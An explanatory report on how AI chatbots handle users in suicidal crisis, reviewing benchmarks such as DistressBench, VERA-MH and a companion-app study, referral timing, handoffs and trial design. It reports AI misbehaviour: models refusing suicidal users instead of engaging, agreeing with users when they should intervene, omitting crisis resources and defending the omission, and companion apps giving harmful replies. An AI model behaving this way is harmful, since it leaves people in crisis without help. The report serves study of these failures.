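Alerts depend on settings that many users have never opened, but nearly everyone who tells a chatbot they want to die gets a reply from the model. Researchers used to test mainly whether models refused dangerous requests or produced something harmful. In several tests from 2026, they also check whether the reply gives the help it should.

Plainly harmful replies have become much rarer. In August 2026, the research organization Transluce announced results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models released since May 2024. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected people with human support more often than older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still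 helped with creative writing when the details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and a few helped with farewell notes.

Readers can infer little about today's models from results for models from 2024 and 2025. Even the 2026 tests are slightly out of date, because companies have released newer models since.

### How DistressBench scores a reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what replies leave out. The researchers, from the AI data company Scale AI, tested 25 models from ten developers on 718 conversations in English. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages. The user writes once in 299 conversations and exactly three times in nearly all of the other 419.

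The conversations cover 23 kinds of distress, including grief, psychosis and eating disorders. Only 118 conversations are in the three categories named for suicidal thoughts, suicide planning and the aftermath of an attempt, so the overall scores cover much more than acute suicidal states.

Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 criteria that a good reply should meet, and each criterion has a weight from 1 to 20. An AI model drafted most of the lists, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many more, for a total of 6,901. Three AI judges decide whether a reply meets each criterion, and the majority wins. The score is

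(total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all the criteria).

Suppose a shortened scoring list for the invented exchange gave 18 points for naming 988, 12 for acknowledging the user's pain without agreeing that it is hopeless, 10 for suggesting something that could reduce the distress, and 5 for saying that the chatbot is not a clinician. A warm reply that did only the first two would score 30 out of 45, or 67%.

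A model's overall score is its average across all 718 conversations, each run three times. In the longer conversations, only the last reply counts. On a sample of 75 conversations, the AI judges agreed with three clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another. A second panel of entirely different judges gave somewhat lower scores but ranked the models in almost the same order.

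### What the replies contain

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. An older Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick, came last with 41.2%, mostly because it often failed to detect that the user was in a crisis. Reference replies that clinicians had written or edited scored 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the criteria.

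Complete replies were rare. Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%.

Rein and colleagues sorted the criteria into seven dimensions. The best score in the table for each dimension is the highest that any model achieved.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
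| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the distress and what kind it is | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give the right crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate, with steps that could reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Say that it is not a clinician or a replacement for one | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models did best on criteria that only required them to avoid a mistake. They scored lowest on disclaimers, but this matters less because clinicians gave those criteria only about 5% of the total weight. Leaving them out raises no model's score by more than four percentage points. The model that drafted the criteria had also asked for a disclaimer on every list, whether or not the conversation needed one. Still, Ursula Whiteside wants chatbots to remind users repeatedly that they are machines, and most models hardly ever do.

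The weak result on de-escalation is more worrying. A user writing at one in the morning would probably get sympathy and a phone number from the median model, but often nothing to do in the next ten minutes. The 46.0% measures only whether replies contained suitable steps. The test involved no real users, so it could not show whether those steps reduced distress.

Models did no better as the danger grew. Average scores were 70.5% when the user was thinking about harming themselves, 70.0% when they were planning it and 71.9% when they were acting on it. Each conversation has its own criteria, so the replies may have differed between stages, but they fell about equally short of what clinicians wanted.

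Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final message in 7.5% of attempts, and the next version, Fable 5.1, did so in 1.7%. For Fable 5, this happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. The pattern suggests a filter that reacts to hostility more than to danger. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they reached the model, and people using Claude's own app may never encounter it.

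### Recognizing a crisis without acting on it fully

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one resource the clinician had specified, such as a particular crisis service or safety step. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported for TIME that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the DistressBench conversations with a missing resource and found that most still offered some route to human help. This suggests that chatbots leave fewer than a third of users in crisis without help.

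| In 200 conversations with a missing resource | Share |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere | 77.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service in the final reply | 58.5% |
| No route that suited the level of danger | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

Models did not direct the user to any human help in about 2% (5.5% of 35.3%) of the conversations where they had fully recognized the crisis. More often, the reply recommended something general, such as talking to a professional, when the clinician wanted a specific service, or the last reply named no service although an earlier one had.

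The 35.3% figure also excludes conversations in which the model did not fully recognize the crisis, which made up about a third of the total across the 25 models. If these also count as failures, models met every recognition and resource criterion in only about 44% of conversations. However, clinicians agreed with one another least about recognition. Some wanted the reply to name the danger outright, while others accepted a reply that acted on it without naming it.

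In a 2026 Harvard Business School working paper, Bentley, Van Ark and colleagues report the same imbalance between recognizing a crisis and acting on it. They used different conversations, criteria and judges from Scale AI, so the pattern is unlikely to be due only to the design of Scale AI's test. Whiteside co-wrote the paper.

### Longer replies and models' own preferences

Longer replies tended to score higher on DistressBench, with a correlation of 0.43 among replies to the same conversation. This is partly because models aren't shown the scoring criteria, and a reply that covers more topics will meet more of them. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 for the typical model. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since including a crisis number or a safety plan also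 makes a reply longer.

Reply length explains much less about the missing resources. Models left out a resource in 36.5% of the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7% of the longest quarter.

A reply of 747 words takes about three minutes to read. If Shneidman was right that mental pain narrows a person's thinking, someone at the worst point of a crisis may not finish it. A shorter reply with one phone number and one question might help more, even if it scored lower on DistressBench, but the benchmark can't test whether it would.

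The researchers also tested whether models leave things out because they can't tell a complete reply from an incomplete one. They showed 22 models pairs of unlabeled replies in random order. One was the model's own reply, which had missed a criterion, and the other was a clinician's reference reply that met it. Each model first chose the better message to send. It then saw the criterion and had to say which reply met it.

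Models could identify the reply that met the criterion but did not consider it the better message in cases that accounted for 85.0% of the scoring weight they lost. Cases where they could not tell the two replies apart accounted for only 4.1%. In their explanations, models explicitly defended the omission in 39.4% of cases involving resources and 33.6% of those involving de-escalation.

Models' preference for their own replies is partly about style. They chose the alternative 10.4% of the time when it was the clinician's reply, but 34.0% when it was another model's reply that met the same criterion. Length also had some influence, but they still chose their own reply in 92.8% of pairs of similar length. Choosing between finished replies also doesn't show why a model wrote the incomplete one.

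These models can mostly recognize a crisis resource, but their judgments of what makes a good reply seem to differ from clinicians', and the test can't show which are right. Omitting a suggestion that a clinician would include might sometimes be justified. But it is hard to defend leaving that choice to whatever preferences training happened to produce when a company can instruct the model instead.

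### Telling the model what to do

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such instructions help. The study gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It separately varied whether the model received labels describing the post's content, such as loneliness, feeling like a burden or self-harm, and whether it received guidance that clinicians had helped write.

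| | No guidance | Clinician guidance |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | The post alone | The post and the guidance |
| Labels | The post and its labels | The post, its labels and the guidance |

The guidance distinguishes three levels of concern. At the highest level, the model should put immediate safety first, give crisis resources and connect the person with someone they trust. At the middle level, it should validate the person's feelings and check directly whether they are safe. At the lowest level, it should respond with empathy and not treat the conversation as an emergency.

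An AI judge then assessed the replies for refusal and response risk. Refusal included replies that offered only a disclaimer or a referral instead of engaging with the person. Response risk meant that a reply had at least one of 29 faults, such as ignoring the distress, giving inaccurate information or agreeing uncritically.

When models were given only the post, three of the eight accounted for most of the refusals, and the other five rarely refused. Risky replies were common even among models that engaged. On the Reddit posts, the share of risky replies ranged from 17.8% to 63.9% across models.

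Labels made models more likely to engage but did not reliably make their replies safer. On the Reddit posts, response risk rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. The refusal rate of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while its share of risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Some models whose replies had been too inattentive now recommended irrelevant or unreliable resources.

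Guidance alone significantly reduced response risk in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts) and reduced refusal in the models that refused most. Guidance and labels together reduced risk in all 24, to between 1.9% and 3.3% of replies on the Reddit posts. Experiments on the models' internal workings suggested that models refuse suicidal people partly through the same mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests, but that switching off this mechanism is not enough to produce a safe reply.

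This is encouraging because a company can add guidance without training a new model. But the size of the improvement may not carry over to current chatbots, because most of the eight models were small and the posts were single messages written for other people. Goel and colleagues also developed the checklist of faults along with the guidance, so the guidance may have steered models toward scoring well on the checklist.

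DistressBench gave its models only a general instruction to be helpful, whereas companies' own apps add further instructions. With special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Transluce compared models in the consumer apps with the same models reached directly. It found that, apart from crisis banners, the models were not generally safer in the apps. Either the apps' instructions lack guidance of this kind or such guidance makes less difference to newer models.

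### Whether models keep the conversation open

A model whose first reply is good may not respond well later in the conversation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) examined how replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model from 2025, changed as a user disclosed more. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, in each of seven messages. The participants then checked 829 replies for five behaviors that clinicians consider basic to a safe response.

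| Behavior | How often the model did it |
|---|---|
| Names the risk directly | 27% of first replies about past suicidal thoughts; 85% of those about past self-injury |
| Shows empathy or concern | Nearly always |
| Encourages the user to seek support | Nearly always |
| Gives a specific resource, such as a crisis line | 41% |
| Invites the user to keep talking about the risk | 14% |

The model became less likely to invite the user to keep talking as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start to 0.8% by the seventh message. Over the same period, the model became more likely to name the risk. Judd and colleagues think a user could experience this combination as stigma or abandonment.

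The study can't show that the model withdrew because of the risk. Every message added a risk factor, so the number of risk factors and the length of the conversation rose together, and the model might have stopped inviting further discussion in any long conversation. The clients also mostly described their history rather than saying that tonight was far worse than usual. The study tested a single older model, so it is weak evidence about other models.

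Judd and colleagues counted only invitations to discuss the risk itself. That matters because not everyone would count fewer invitations in general as a failure. Common Sense Media objected to chatbots that end every reply with a question, and Varadarajan and colleagues linked encouragement to keep talking with reliance on AI. But "What has made tonight so much worse?" serves a different purpose from "What else would you like to chat about?", and a reply can ask about the risk while still directing the user to a person.

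Newer tests use AI to play the user, so that each message responds to what the chatbot has just written. In Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, an AI model plays 100 characters, of whom 90 have some level of suicide risk and ten have none. The researchers recommend two conversations per character, with up to 30 turns each. A second AI model then works through as many as 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes-or-no. They cover five areas:

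- whether the chatbot detects possible risk
- whether it confirms the risk by asking about it
- whether it guides the user to human care
- whether it is supportive
- whether it is open about the limits of AI

DistressBench has no separate dimension for the second area, asking the user directly about suicide. The simulated users can also leave when they no longer expect anything useful, and many did so, apparently in frustration. For each area, VERA-MH reports how often the chatbot followed best practice, fell short with little potential for harm, or risked serious harm, without combining the results into one score. Belli and colleagues have applied it to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

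*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared an earlier version with clinicians' ratings and found it reliable. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a broader test that also covers everyday stress and relationships, so a model could score well overall and still handle crises poorly.

Very long conversations remain hard for at least some models. For a small addition to DistressBench, testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and tried to wear down its safeguards. In 18 of them, the model failed seriously at least once, most often by agreeing with the user when it should have intervened. Ordinary users don't usually try to wear down safeguards, but someone who returns to the same despairing thoughts for hours could do so unintentionally.

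### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots

Products can differ much more than the leading models do on DistressBench. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared four general-purpose chatbots with Character.AI and Replika, two apps that offer AI friends and partners. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

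The researchers ran 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each through the products' public interfaces. An AI model played six characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who were having suicidal thoughts or planning suicide. Another AI model flagged nine kinds of harmful behavior, including agreeing with harmful beliefs, playing down the danger and taking the place of professional care.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
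|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps referred users to crisis help far less often than the general-purpose chatbots (5.4% compared with 82.9%). All three Character.AI characters used the same underlying model and did badly, so a character's professional title did not protect users.

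The products also differed in how they responded when the user moved from suicidal thoughts to planning. The share of GPT-5.5 conversations with five or more flags fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65.0% to 100%. Grok fully recognized the crisis in 85% of its conversations overall, so recognition alone was not enough to prevent harmful replies. Across the general-purpose chatbots, better recognition was associated with only slightly fewer harmful replies. The paper's conclusion that the two moved together overstates this link.

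Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but they did not check the AI judge's decisions against the transcripts. The judge was also an OpenAI model, and one of the models it assessed was from OpenAI too. Ordinary judging errors could not easily explain the wide gap between Claude and Character.AI, but they could explain the smaller gap between Claude and GPT-5.5. Even Claude and GPT-5.5 were flagged for at least one harmful behavior in nearly half of their conversations.

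### Which position current behavior resembles

General-purpose chatbots today are closest to a gentler form of the first position, immediate referral. They usually recognize the crisis, respond with sympathy and point to a crisis line or other human help. Few now use a hard stop, so the user can keep typing, but may still not reach a person. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots also rarely ask what is stopping a user from getting help. Chatbots therefore mostly lack the persistence that the second position calls for.

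Models are even weaker at helping the person delay acting, judging by the median de-escalation score of 46.0%. Whether someone else is alerted depends on the product, and these scores for replies don't measure it. Grok is an exception to the general pattern, and the companion apps don't fit any of the four positions because they often keep the user talking without directing them to anyone.

None of these tests can show whether a reply kept someone alive, because a simulated user can't call 988, go into another room or wake their sister, and has no later outcome to measure. The scores are only loosely related even to clinicians' overall judgment. In the DistressBench sample, replies that clinicians would have been willing to send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for replies they would not have sent. The clinicians also barely agreed with one another on which replies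 they would send.

Neither DistressBench nor the Koko trial measured suicide attempts, but the trial came closer because real people were asked whether they had used a crisis service. A chatbot that improves from 71% to 88% on DistressBench might prevent more deaths, the same number, or fewer if its replies have become too long for a person in crisis to read.

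## When in the conversation the referral should come

Under all four positions, the goal is for a suicidal user to reach another person. They differ mainly on how soon the chatbot should refer the user and what it should do if the user doesn't go. Most current chatbots give a referral in their first reply. Nepal and colleagues found one in 99.7% of their 2,550 scripted conversations, and 72.6% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. After the first reply, the chatbots differed widely from one another.

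### Four schedules

| Schedule | First reply | Later replies |
|---|---|---|
| Referral alone | The crisis line's number | None, or the same number again |
| Referral with engagement | The number and a question about tonight | The conversation goes on, and the number may not come back |
| Engagement first | A question about tonight | The number, once the user seems ready |
| Referral followed up | The number and a question about tonight | The chatbot asks whether the user has reached anyone and what is stopping them, until someone answers |

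Little evidence exists on showing a helpline number and nothing else. Google puts helpline numbers above the results of suicide-related searches, but according to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, nobody had published data on whether this changes how many people use helplines. The Koko trial didn't test ending the interaction after showing a number either, because its control group could keep using the app.

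The trial is still the best evidence for combining a referral with engagement, since its extra question and message raised the use of services. Users who said they were "very likely" to try a service got no further messages, because Jaroszewski and colleagues did not want to get in their way. Of those who answered the follow-up, 69.0% said they had used a service. Similarly, if a user tells a chatbot that they are about to call, the chatbot should encourage them to call now and save its other questions for later.

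The way people train helpers gives some support for engaging before referring. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a widely used method called QPR, for "question, persuade, refer", which teaches members of the public to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and then refer them. Unlike a neighbor using QPR, though, a chatbot can't see the person or sit with them while they call, and the user may close the window before it gives the referral.

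A trial on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, shows how often that might happen. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited people whose answers to an anonymous self-test showed severe suicidal thoughts and who were reluctant to contact the helpline. The website sent anyone who seemed likely to make contact straight to the helpline's details. The other 1,222 chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counselor. Half then read a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counselors and someone who had sought help. The other half read general advice. At the end, everyone could choose between buttons marked "exit" and "helpline".

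Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those given the tailored message chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those given general advice. The difference could easily be chance. The tailored message made people rate themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later, by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody could check whether they did.

More than a third of the people in the trial (450 of 1,222) closed the page before finishing. If a chatbot waited until its fifth message to give the helpline number, some users would probably leave before seeing it. About a third of those who stayed in the trial chose the helpline, even though they were reluctant at first. Normally, fewer than 10% of people with severe scores on the self-test go on to the page about contacting 113. The two groups aren't comparable because the trial's participants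 were volunteers, and clicking a button isn't the same as talking to a counselor. Still, it may help to end a message with a plain choice, such as "Would you like to call now, or text?"

The Dutch study and the Koko trial measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Koko asked people hours later whether they had used any service, while 113 recorded what they clicked within minutes. Addressing someone's worries may make them more willing to seek help later but not immediately, which would be a serious limitation in a crisis that lasts an hour or two.

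### How long to persist

Following up a referral means raising it again after the user has said no. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, the simulated user declined help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 recommended it again after an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash after 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

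How long a model keeps recommending help is not enough to judge how well it cares for the user. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked about the user's safety once the user had changed the subject (0.7% of replies). The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but seldom mentioned outside help again. GPT-5.6 Luna kept recommending help through an average of 8.17 refusals and also asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the change of subject.

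A chatbot can also repeat a referral without any effect. Responding to a lawsuit over a user's death, Google said that Gemini had referred the user to a crisis hotline "many times". A referral that has already failed several times is unlikely to work if it is repeated unchanged. It seems better to raise the subject differently, by asking what went wrong last time or suggesting a different person to contact.

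No trial appears to have compared the four schedules among people in a suicidal crisis. Nepal and colleagues say that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

### What a delay costs

A simple model can illustrate why a delay matters. Its rates are invented, so it doesn't predict what any person will do.

Suppose that everyone in a group is in an acute suicidal state when they write to a chatbot. The state subsides at a constant rate *s* per hour. While it lasts, people act on their suicidal thoughts at a constant rate *a* per hour. After *d* hours, a share e^(−(*a*+*s*)*d*) of the group is still in the state and has not acted. Of all the attempts the group would make without help, the share that has already happened by then is

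1 − e^(−(*a* + *s*)*d*).

This is the share of the danger that has passed before help arrives. If *a* is 0.05 and the average state lasts 1.4 hours, close to the dense estimate from Coppersmith and colleagues, then *s* is 1/1.4, or 0.714, and the two rates add up to 0.764. If help arrives after five minutes, 6% of the danger has passed. If it arrives after an hour, 53% has passed. If the average state lasts 9.5 hours instead, as in the sparse estimate, only 14% has passed after an hour.

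Of 1,000 people with short suicidal states, 65 would make an attempt without help, 35 of them in the first hour. Of 1,000 people with long states, 322 would, 46 of them in the first hour. The first hour is therefore about equally dangerous for both groups, but help that arrives at the end of it could still prevent 276 attempts in the group with long states and only 30 in the group with short ones.

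The value of *a* is a guess, and it is probably too high for most people who mention suicide to a chatbot. For short states, a lower value would hardly change the percentages. If *a* were ten times smaller, an hour's delay would still mean a 51% loss, because most of the danger passes when the state subsides.

The model also assumes that the danger is the same in every minute of the state, that everyone faces the same danger, and that help works completely as soon as it arrives. These assumptions make late help look better than it is. For short states, the model puts only 12% of attempts in the first ten minutes. Nearly half of the patients interviewed by Deisenhammer and colleagues had acted within ten minutes of their first persisting thought of suicide. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the interviews measured time from that thought and the model measures it from a message.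 But if half of attempts did happen in the first ten minutes, help that took ten minutes to arrive would be too late to prevent them. People also differ in how close they are to acting, and those who are closest tend to act first, which puts more of the attempts near the start.

### Comparing the ways to reach someone

With the same rates, the model gives a rough comparison of the main ways to reach a person. The delays are assumptions about how long someone takes to answer.

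| Route | Assumed delay | Danger past, average state of 1.4 hours | Danger past, average state of 9.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| User calls the crisis line at once and gets through | 5 minutes | 6% | 1% |
| Crisis line with a long queue | 20 minutes | 22% | 5% |
| Friend messaged during the chat | 30 minutes | 32% | 7% |
| Reviewed alert, seen at once | 1 hour | 53% | 14% |
| Reviewed alert, seen at breakfast | 7 hours | Over 99% | 66% |

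An immediate call is the fastest route, but it only helps people who make it. Suppose one user in five would call at once, while two in five would message a friend who answers half an hour later. With short states, calls would come in time for about 19% of the danger (0.2 × 94%) and friends' replies for about 27% (0.4 × 68%). It makes sense to offer both, because a slower route can do more good if more people are willing to use it.

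By the same reasoning, holding the number back for ten minutes to engage the person first is worthwhile with short states only if it makes people at least 14% more likely to use the number, since e^(0.764 × 10/60) is about 1.14. The Koko trial found a larger increase, 23%, but Koko showed the services first, so it got that increase without any delay. Unless seeing the number early drives people away, there is no reason to wait. Some users find a crisis number off-putting, but nobody has measured whether it puts them off less ten minutes later.

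Reviewed alerts do poorly in the table partly because it assumes that review takes a full hour, the limit OpenAI sets. Review can be much faster. On Koko, trained moderators judged uncertain posts in 77 seconds on average, with three moderators reviewing each post independently. They were reading short posts instead of long conversations, and software handled the clear cases. Even so, a company that treated review as urgent could probably eliminate most of the hour, and the wait for a sleeping relative would then be the larger problem.

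### Warm handoffs

*Social prescribing for suicide prevention*, a proposal for Australia, distinguishes warm handoffs, which take place in front of the patient, from signposting, which means giving someone advice and expecting them to follow it alone. Almost all chatbot referrals are currently signposting.

The evidence for doing more is encouraging but indirect. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression or anxiety. *Community Aftercare Linkage and Acute Clinical Outcomes* cites a meta-analysis by Doupnik and colleagues in which patients who received a brief suicide prevention intervention in acute care were more likely to get follow-up care and made fewer later attempts. Much later contact may do less. *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services* describes a French trial with 605 patients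 in which staff phoned one month and three months after discharge. The calls made no significant difference to repeat attempts over 13 months.

Already having a therapist or doctor also seems to help people follow through on a referral. Hoffberg and colleagues report that in the study of crisis line callers whom counselors had referred to health care, 76.7% of those already in treatment followed through, compared with 26.1% of the rest. A chatbot should therefore ask early whether the user has a therapist or doctor, even if that person won't answer until morning.

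All of this concerns staff who connect patients with later treatment. A chatbot in an acute crisis would have to make the connection within minutes, and nobody has tested whether that works. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, call for tests in which a chatbot connects young people directly with a crisis counselor in real time. They list unsettled questions, including how a transfer would start, what happens if no counselor is free, and who is legally responsible. All four work at Crisis Text Line, which might receive such transfers, so they know the practical problems but also have an interest in the results.

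The simplest handoff is a button that starts a call or chat, like the one-touch panel in Gemini. This saves the user from copying a number, but the chatbot gets no signal of whether anyone answered. A fuller version would open the crisis line's chat inside the same window. With the user's permission, the chatbot could send the counselor a two-sentence summary so the user doesn't have to explain everything again. The chatbot would stay in the conversation until the counselor had written and the user had replied, so it could confirm the contact without relying on the user's word.

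If the user would rather contact a friend, some new personal assistants can send the message for them. The assistant should first show the user the exact words and wait for a clear yes, because a message about suicide can't be taken back.

Capacity may be the hardest obstacle to transferring users to crisis lines. 988 has averaged roughly 110,000 contacts a week since its launch. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate accepted a transfer, that would add 120,000 contacts a week. 988 would receive only some of them, because these people live all over the world, but any large handoff scheme would need funding for more counselors. Without it, everyone would wait longer, including people who called on their own.

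It should be possible to find out how well the simpler buttons work. According to Zuromski and colleagues, the companies hold data on who clicks them but don't share it with outside researchers.

### Referrals that disappear or don't work

Even a well-timed referral doesn't help if it is no longer there when the user wants it. Rein and colleagues checked for this in 200 conversations with a missing resource. In 25 of the 120 that had more than one turn (21%), the model offered a route to human help early on but left it out of the last reply. The rate across all conversations is presumably lower, since the sample includes only those in which something was missing.

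In a conversation of three messages, the model may not need to repeat the crisis line's number, because it is still on the screen. After an hour, the number could be far up the page, and someone who refused it earlier may be ready to use it. The product can keep the number visible more reliably than the model can. Gemini's crisis panel stays on the screen, while Claude's banner doesn't return for about two hours, so Claude relies more on the model to repeat the number.

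Usage limits can end a conversation. In *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, Hepburn described a test in which she told Claude that she was suicidal and needed help right away. She had a paid membership but had reached her message limit. She got a reply with the time the limit would end and a suggestion that she might be able to continue with another model, but no crisis line. The model was from early 2025, and Anthropic may have changed this since. The problem is worse for any referral schedule that relies on staying with the user, because a long conversation uses up the allowance. Hepburn argues that a chatbot should respond to an emergency even after the limit. A fixed message with a crisis line would cost the company almost nothing, and letting the conversation continue would be better.

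Claude Fable 5's blank replies in DistressBench raise a similar problem. Of 176 stretches of blank replies, 143 began with the model's first reply, so the user would have received nothing from the start. A crisis panel that doesn't depend on the model's text would still appear.

A crisis number can also be wrong for the user's location. 988 is useless to someone in Manchester, England, who may not try a second number if the first fails. Zuromski and colleagues cite a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often gave inaccurate information about them. DistressBench can't detect much of this because its criteria assume that users are in the United States. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* scores apps on seven dimensions, one of which is location and language.

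If a chatbot asks for the user's country before giving any number, the user has to send another message to get one, and some users would leave first. The chatbot can instead give a number right away, based on the country in the account settings if it has one, and say which country the number is for. In the same reply, it can add an international directory such as Find A Helpline and ask where the user is. It should correct the number, if needed, as soon as the user answers. In one conversation that Nepal and colleagues quote, Claude Opus 5 did most of this by giving crisis lines for the United States and the United Kingdom and a website for other countries.

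### Imminent danger and long-standing thoughts

How urgent a referral is depends on how close the person is to acting. Consider someone who writes that they wish they wouldn't wake up, that they have felt this way most nights for years, and that tonight is no different. Suppose this state lasts 30 days on average and that people in it act at a rate of 0.001 per hour. In the model, only about a quarter of one percent of the total danger then falls within an hour's delay, so there is time to listen before making the referral.

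Responding with alarm and urging this person to call emergency services could also do harm, because they may conclude that they can't mention these thoughts anywhere. Nobody has measured how often this happens with chatbots, but Saltz and Leibowicz report a related dispute among clinicians over whether to assign risk levels. A person may act soon after being labeled "low risk", while a "high risk" label may leave someone suffering in the mental health system after the distress has passed.

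For their sample, Rein and colleagues counted a reply to someone in imminent danger as adequate if it named a crisis line or emergency service, or told the user to get someone physically present. If the danger wasn't imminent, any route to human help was enough, including a friend or a doctor's appointment. Current chatbots only partly make this distinction. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, a user who expressed an intent to act got only 1.26 more referrals after refusing one than a user with a passive wish to be dead. But the odds that the chatbot would return to the referral after a change of subject were ten times as high for the user who expressed intent.

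This rule is hard to apply. A researcher checked 20 of the conversations that an AI had coded for DistressBench, and agreed with the AI on only 14 of them about whether the danger was imminent. In the other six, the researcher saw imminent danger and the AI did not. The sample is small, but it suggests that a chatbot shouldn't withhold a crisis number because it judges the danger to be low.

The number can appear in the first reply in both cases, with a different emphasis. To the person with long-standing thoughts, the chatbot could write, "I'm glad you told me. If it ever gets more urgent, you can call or text 988 at any hour. Is tonight like the other nights, or is something different?" The user in the invented exchange has already said that tonight is far worse, so the number should come first, followed by one question about whether they might act on these thoughts tonight. If they say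 yes, the chatbot should next help them call someone or be with someone in person, and the conversation about the past few months can wait.

The answer can change within an evening. Suicidal desire tends to rise two or three hours before intent does, so if the person with long-standing thoughts is still writing at midnight, the chatbot should ask again.

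## How crisis responses can be tested ethically

A chatbot that asks about suicidal thoughts again at midnight might keep someone safe, annoy them or make no difference. Researchers can't learn which from simulated users, so they eventually have to study real people. Suicide attempts are rare even among people who say they are suicidal, so a study needs a great many participants to detect a change. Researchers also can't ethically test a reply by leaving some suicidal people without help and counting how many make an attempt.

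Leaving replies untested also carries risks. Whenever a company changes how its chatbot responds to suicidal users, it is in effect experimenting on all of them without their consent or a comparison group.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new reply lowers the share of suicidal users who attempt suicide in the following months from 1.0% to 0.8%. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, four in five trials of that size would detect it. They also usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Each group then needs about

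n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected in the two groups. The 7.85 is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)², and those two numbers come from the 5% and the 80%. For this trial, the part in square brackets is 0.0178 and (p₁ − p₂)² is 0.000004, so n is about 35,000.

| Change the trial should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Deaths fall from 0.10% to 0.08% | 350,000 |
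| Attempts fall from 1.0% to 0.8% | 35,000 |
| Attempts fall from 1.0% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| Contact with help rises from 20% to 25% | 1,100 |

With 35,000 people per group, researchers would expect 350 attempts in one group and 280 in the other. Even a modest number of unreported attempts could hide that difference of 70.

A trial should include only people who have agreed to take part, so it could recruit only a small fraction of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate. If 100,000 adults signed up in advance and 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, the trial would gain 150 participants a week. It would take about 15 weeks to reach 2,200 people, enough to study contact with help, and about nine years to reach 70,000. Recruitment would be slower than this because some people would have more than one crisis, but it could be faster if volunteers were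 at higher risk than other users.

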